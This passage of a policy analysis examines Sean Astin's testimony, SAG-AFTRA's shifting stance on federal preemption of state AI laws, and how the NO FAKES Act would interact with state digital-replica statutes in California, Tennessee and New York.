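This claim is hard to reconcile with the union's account of its work in California. When Newsom signed AB 2602 and AB 1836 in 2024, SAG-AFTRA said the laws would give people "more agency" over their voice and likeness. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, told CBS News that "we basically drafted the bills" with the legislators' offices. The entertainment unions also treated state laws as real protection in their December 2025 statement through the Department for Professional Employees, AFL-CIO. Only eight months before he testified, Astin had called California's protections enforceable.

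Mohr described the law more accurately than Astin when he told Fitzgerald that state laws cover many of the harms from unauthorised replicas, but that there is no federal remedy. Astin's description is closer to the truth for living Californians copied in non-commercial works, and for people in states with no replica law.

A better defence of Astin's claim is that lawsuits are too slow. In his example, the damage happens as soon as people see the video. SB 683's two-day deadline starts only after a judge issues an order. Before that, the performer has to find a lawyer and someone to sue, and the person who made the fake may be anonymous or abroad.

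A person could sue the platform instead, but section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The law has an exception for intellectual property, and courts disagree about whether that includes state rights of publicity. The federal appeals court that covers California held in 2007 that the exception applies only to federal intellectual property, but the one that covers Pennsylvania disagreed in 2021. A federal intellectual property right in voice and likeness would fit the exception under either reading. That is a good reason for Congress to act, and a stronger one than Astin gave.

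The day after the hearing, Astin was more careful about federal law. In a Roll Call interview, *For Sean Astin, it's see and be seen … on C-SPAN* (2026), he acknowledged that platforms take down sexually explicit fakes, but said that for other fakes "there's no recourse". That is still too broad, given the laws in Tennessee and Illinois. He also said the NO FAKES Act would create an individual intellectual property right in voice and likeness "for the first time". The right would be new in federal law, but Tennessee already has one.

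### What would ownership add?

Congress could let people sue over replicas without making a likeness property, just as people can sue for libel without owning their reputation. Property rights are usually easier to license and pass on to heirs, and a company with an exclusive licence may be able to sue as well. These features help a star, an estate or a record label much more than Astin's 14-year-old, whose likeness has no market value. The teenager needs the fake removed quickly, and perhaps a fixed sum in damages so that nobody has to prove lost income, and Congress could provide both without creating a property right.

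Owning their likeness also carries a risk for performers, because they could sell it. Astin's argument started from the fact that performers trade on their likeness for a living, though he also called identity a "God-given gift", which suggests that nobody should be able to take it away. A young actor without a lawyer might sign a contract that gives away too much, and AB 2602 exists because of contracts like that. A federal law could allow licences but forbid outright sales, or limit how long a licence lasts. Whether ownership would leave performers better off depends heavily on such details, which Astin's testimony doesn't cover.

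Some critics think the whole approach is wrong. Katharine Trendacosta of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in *Tell Congress* (2026) that the NO FAKES Act would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of replicas. Her point about privacy is a fair objection to the property argument, since humiliation isn't a lost licensing fee. It is a weaker objection to Astin's answers at the hearing, which were mostly about getting fakes taken down. Fast takedowns would help the teenager most, but they also create the danger Mohr described and are among the riskiest measures for free speech.

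Astin replies that replicas threaten free speech too. He told Roll Call that a fake of him talking about a controversial issue would take away his First Amendment right to stay silent or to say the opposite. This fails as constitutional law because the First Amendment restricts the government, not private people who make replicas. It works better as a moral argument. Faking someone's speech interferes with their ability to speak for themselves, and a court might accept preventing that as a good reason for a narrow law.

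### What he left out

Astin didn't mention state laws or preemption in either version of his testimony, though others at the hearing did. Issa complained about "hodgepodge" state laws. Raskin criticised proposals to wipe out state legal claims "with no federal regulation at all". Mohr wanted federal law to replace more of the state rules on replicas. None of the three asked Astin about either subject.

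Astin's silence on preemption is poor evidence that he supports it. He had praised California's legislature the previous October, and someone can want a national right while expecting rights under state law to survive. But he also told Raskin that only Congress could provide the protection performers need, and he did not say what should happen to the protection states already provide.

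## Which kinds of federal preemption does the union accept?

In 2025 SAG-AFTRA signed two letters against the moratorium on state AI laws, and in December it welcomed Congress's decision to leave the moratorium out of the defence bill. Less than four months later it welcomed the National Policy Framework, a White House plan to override many state AI laws. These positions conflict, but less than the headline "strongly supports" suggests. In the statement of 26 March 2026 quoted by TheWrap, the union "welcomes" the framework as a whole and says it "strongly support[s]" only the part about a federal law against digital replica abuse.

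### What the White House proposed

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has no legal force, recommends that Congress "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". States would keep their zoning powers, the rules for their own use of AI, and laws of general applicability, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They could no longer regulate AI development, penalise developers when third parties use their models to break the law, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

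The list of exemptions does not include laws on performers' likenesses, and some of these limits could affect them. A human impressionist can usually play a dead film star without asking the heirs, but a producer who uses a digital replica of the star in California needs their consent under AB 1836. A studio could argue that this requirement burdens the use of AI for something otherwise lawful. The limit on penalising developers might also weaken Tennessee's rule on cloning tools, although the state could answer that it punishes a company for distributing the tool, not for what customers do with it.

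The White House was less firm about protecting performers than about preemption. It said Congress "should consider" a federal law against distributing AI replicas or using them commercially without permission, with exceptions for parody, news and other protected expression. Congress could therefore override the state laws, consider a replica law and reject it, and still have followed the recommendations.

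The administration believes that training AI on copyrighted material is lawful but wants the courts to settle the question without interference from Congress. It also suggests letting rights holders negotiate payment from AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law, as long as Congress doesn't decide when a company needs a licence.

SAG-AFTRA agreed that courts should resolve the training disputes "without the need for new legislation". It wanted licensing to continue in a free market, alongside its collective bargaining, and asked Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act quickly. Nothing in the quoted statement concerns state law. The omission is notable because the union had signed the Human Artistry Campaign's May 2025 letter defending state rules that make AI companies disclose their training material. Such rules are among the most likely to count as regulating AI development, and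 the White House offered no federal substitute for them.

### What the NO FAKES Act would give performers

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, as reported by the Judiciary Committee on 24 June, would give every person a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. People could not sell this right during their lifetime or lose it in bankruptcy. They could license it for up to ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. Licences for minors would be limited to five years and need court approval. These rules would address most of the concern that a young actor might sign away their likeness permanently. They would not apply to licences under a collective agreement that addresses replicas, so union members would depend on what SAG-AFTRA had negotiated.

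Heirs would hold the right for ten years after a person's death. They could then renew it every five years, up to 70 years in total, by showing recent authorised public use of the voice or likeness, such as by keeping an old film on sale.

Anyone who makes a replica available to the public would be liable if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was unauthorised, even if they made no money from it. The Act also covers products that a company designs primarily to copy specific people without permission, products it markets for that purpose, and products with little other commercial use. The maker of a general-purpose voice generator would not be liable for what customers publish. News, satire and criticism are exempt, as are biographical works unless they give the false impression that the person took part.

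Platforms that host other people's uploads would generally become liable only after receiving a notice or court order. To stay protected, a platform would have to remove the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. Sites built mainly on user uploads would also have to take down later copies that match the file's digital fingerprint. The uploader could send a counter-notice, signed in person before a notary, explaining under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake. The platform could then choose to restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the person claiming the right sues, but it would not have to.

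An individual who broke the law would owe at least $5,000 per work, and a company at least $25,000. A platform that had made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. Claimants could instead seek their actual damages plus the offender's profits if that total were higher. They could also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify an anonymous uploader. The Act would count as intellectual property law under section 230, so platforms could not use that statute to block these claims.

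This would help the Los Angeles voice actor whose voice a stranger cloned for a free audio drama. She could have the drama taken down without going to court, and claim $5,000 from the stranger if he knew he had no permission and left it up.

### Which state laws would survive?

The Act would displace any state cause of action that protects voice and likeness rights in connection with a digital replica in an expressive work. Its saving clause exempts statutory and common-law causes of action that already existed on 2 January 2025, if they concern digital replicas or apply to distributors of replica-making products. It also exempts state statutes specifically on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whatever their date.

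The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reads the clause in broadly this way in its account of Senator Marsha Blackburn's broader draft AI bill, which incorporates the NO FAKES Act. Animation Magazine reported that the 2025 version of the Act would have preserved Tennessee's ELVIS Act and California's AB 2602. The other results below are interpretations of the text, and courts could disagree with them.

| State law | In force | Does it give a claim over replicas in expressive works? | Likely result |
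|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee ELVIS Act | 1 July 2024 | Yes | Survives, including toolmakers' liability |
| California AB 2602 | 1 January 2025 | No, it voids contract clauses | Survives |
| California AB 1836 | 1 January 2025 | Yes | Survives |
| California SB 683 | 1 January 2026 | Seldom, it covers commercial uses | Mostly outside the clause |
| New York S.8391 | 11 December 2025 | Yes | May not survive |
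| New York S.8420-A | 9 June 2026 | No, it requires disclosure in advertisements | Outside the clause |

California's two 2024 laws took effect one day before the cut-off, and the timing was probably deliberate. AB 2602 has a second defence against preemption because it doesn't give anyone grounds to sue.

SB 683 is too new for the saving clause, but it only adds a faster court order to section 3344, a cause of action from the 1970s. If a company clones an actor's voice for a diet supplement advertisement, no expressive work is involved and the federal Act does not preempt her state claim. A cloned voice in a video game is a harder case, because a game is both a product and an expressive work. The actor could argue that her cause of action existed in January 2025 and only the remedy is new. The company would reply that section 3344 did not mention replicas then, so it was not a cause of action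 "regarding a digital replica". SB 1111, which expressly brings replicas under the section from 2027, would support the company's reply unless the court accepts that legislators were only clarifying the old law.

S.8391 is the most exposed to preemption. Almost a year after the cut-off, it strengthened claims over the use of dead performers' replicas in films and other expressive works. Because New York had regulated such replicas since 2021, heirs could argue that the legislature only amended an existing cause of action. If they lost, a court might have to decide whether the 2021 rule, with its disclaimer loophole, came back into force.

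The heirs would still have a federal claim, to which a disclaimer is no defence. Losing the state claim would matter most once the federal right had lapsed, which can happen ten years after a performer's death. New York's protection lasts for 40 years after death.

A state that had no replica law or common law claim in January 2025 would also be unable to create its own cause of action over a cloned voice in a song, unless the replica was sexually explicit or related to an election.

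### Did the union change its mind?

The timing is evidence against this explanation. In April 2025, a month before the House passed the moratorium, SAG-AFTRA was already promoting the NO FAKES Act as a "consent-based framework for digital replica uses in expressive works nationwide". The union wanted a national law on replicas the whole time it opposed the moratorium.

The union's emphasis shifted between 2025 and 2026. Its 2025 message included the promise that existing state protections would survive. The union's general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett (2026), wrote in *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* that the Act "replaces today's fragmented state-law patchwork" with a national standard. That overstates the effect of the Act's preemption clause, which leaves older state laws in place and mainly stops states from adding new ones.

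A better explanation is that SAG-AFTRA objects to preemption only when Congress blocks state laws without putting federal protections in their place. This fits its opposition to the moratorium, its support for the NO FAKES Act, and the joint statement of 8 December 2025. Blackburn, who sponsors the Act, made a similar argument when she abandoned her compromise on the moratorium. The Center for American Progress (2025) quotes her as saying that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens".

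The standard in SAG-AFTRA's December statement does not explain the union's response to the White House. The administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI development in general, and it didn't want Congress to legislate on the use of copyrighted work for training either. By that standard, the union should have objected to the part about copyrighted work.

In the union's defence, the framework is not binding, and organisations that lobby Congress often praise the part of a plan they want and ignore the rest. Astin and two other officers went to Washington on the day of the statement, which is consistent with that approach. But the union could have added a sentence about state laws, as it had in December. Without one, readers could easily have mistaken its welcome for support of the whole plan.

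SAG-AFTRA may care so much more about replicas than about other AI rules that it will tolerate broad preemption in exchange for a federal replica law. The AFL-CIO letter it signed in June 2025, which defended state laws on many other subjects, is evidence against this. The union's position on replicas is consistent, but its position on preempting the rest of state AI law is unclear.

### Objections to the NO FAKES Act

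A few senators raised First Amendment concerns before the committee vote but thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. Trendacosta's charge of internet censorship is a stronger objection than theirs.

The counter-notice procedure is good evidence for that view. Someone who posts a lawful parody would have to find a notary, give their address to the person who complained, and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court. Even then, the platform could leave the parody down. Copyright law doesn't require a notary, and it gives platforms a reason to restore material after a valid counter-notice. Fingerprint matching is also a problem, because a journalist might upload the same file to show that it is fake, and a fingerprint doesn't capture the context that the news exemption depends on.

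Bennett replies that the Act covers only highly realistic copies of identifiable people and expressly lists its free speech exemptions. The penalties for false notices help his case. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exemptions in good faith would count as knowing. That should deter careless complaints by studios and record labels, which have money to lose, but it would do less to protect an uploader who can't afford to sue.

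Bennett's constitutional argument is weaker. He relies on *Zacchini*, which concerned a broadcast of a human cannonball's entire performance, and describes the Act as aimed at "commercial exploitation or performance replacement". The comparison with a real performance works fairly well for a studio that uses a replica to avoid hiring an actor, but much less well for a stranger who posts a fictional clip for free, whom the Act also covers. A court could uphold the Act against the studio but not against the stranger.

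Mohr, the software industry's witness in June, has a point in wanting broader preemption, since a company that sells a voice-cloning tool nationwide would have to comply with both the federal Act and Tennessee's. But removing the older laws would cost some performers' families money, because AB 1836's minimum damages of $10,000 are twice the federal minimum for an individual offender. Technology companies also disagree about the bill, and Bennett lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among its supporters.

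Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) describes a different complaint from state lawmakers, who fear that Congress will take away their power to legislate. They were reacting to the Great American AI Act, but the objection also applies to the NO FAKES Act. New York took four years to remove the disclaimer loophole from its law on dead performers. If a state found a similar gap after the NO FAKES Act passed, it would probably have to wait for Congress to fix it.

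Supporters can answer that states would keep control of advertising, contracts, and sexually explicit and election fakes, and that the federal right is broader than what most states now offer. That is a good answer for a performer in a state with no replica law, but it is less reassuring about future technology because Congress has moved slowly. House members introduced a version of the Act in September 2024, according to SAG-AFTRA's timeline, and it still isn't law.

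### Where the bills stood in December 2026

Eight senators from each party introduced the current Senate version of the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026. On 16 June, Fuster (2026) reported in *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* that the union had since published an open letter to Congress with 16,000 signatures. Two days later, the Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the bill, as Eileen McDermott (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*.

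In mid-July, the NO FAKES Act was waiting for the full Senate to consider it (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). There is no sign of a floor vote since, and lawmakers were still debating the bill in late November. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, according to Roll Call (2026). For three years, it would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

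The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists exceptions for general laws, common law remedies, and laws on the use or deployment of AI. The summary does not mention replica laws, but the draft would probably leave them in force because nearly all of them regulate what people publish or put in contracts. It is less certain that Tennessee's rule for toolmakers would stay in force. Selling a singer's cloned voice looks like deployment, but training the model that produces it could count as development.

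State rules on disclosing training material are at greater risk. The draft would replace them with little more than a pilot programme to create a template for documenting models and their data. It offers more in place of state safety laws, since the largest developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire independent auditors. California could not pass a new version of SB 1047, the safety bill Astin supported in 2024, during the freeze, but federal rules would cover some of the same dangers.

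It is unclear whether SAG-AFTRA has taken a position on the draft. If the union applied the reasoning in its December 2025 statement, it could accept the exchange on safety but would have grounds to oppose the freeze on training disclosure.

On 23 July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reporting and catastrophic risk at companies that develop the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The article does not list performers' voices or likenesses among the subjects the bill covers.
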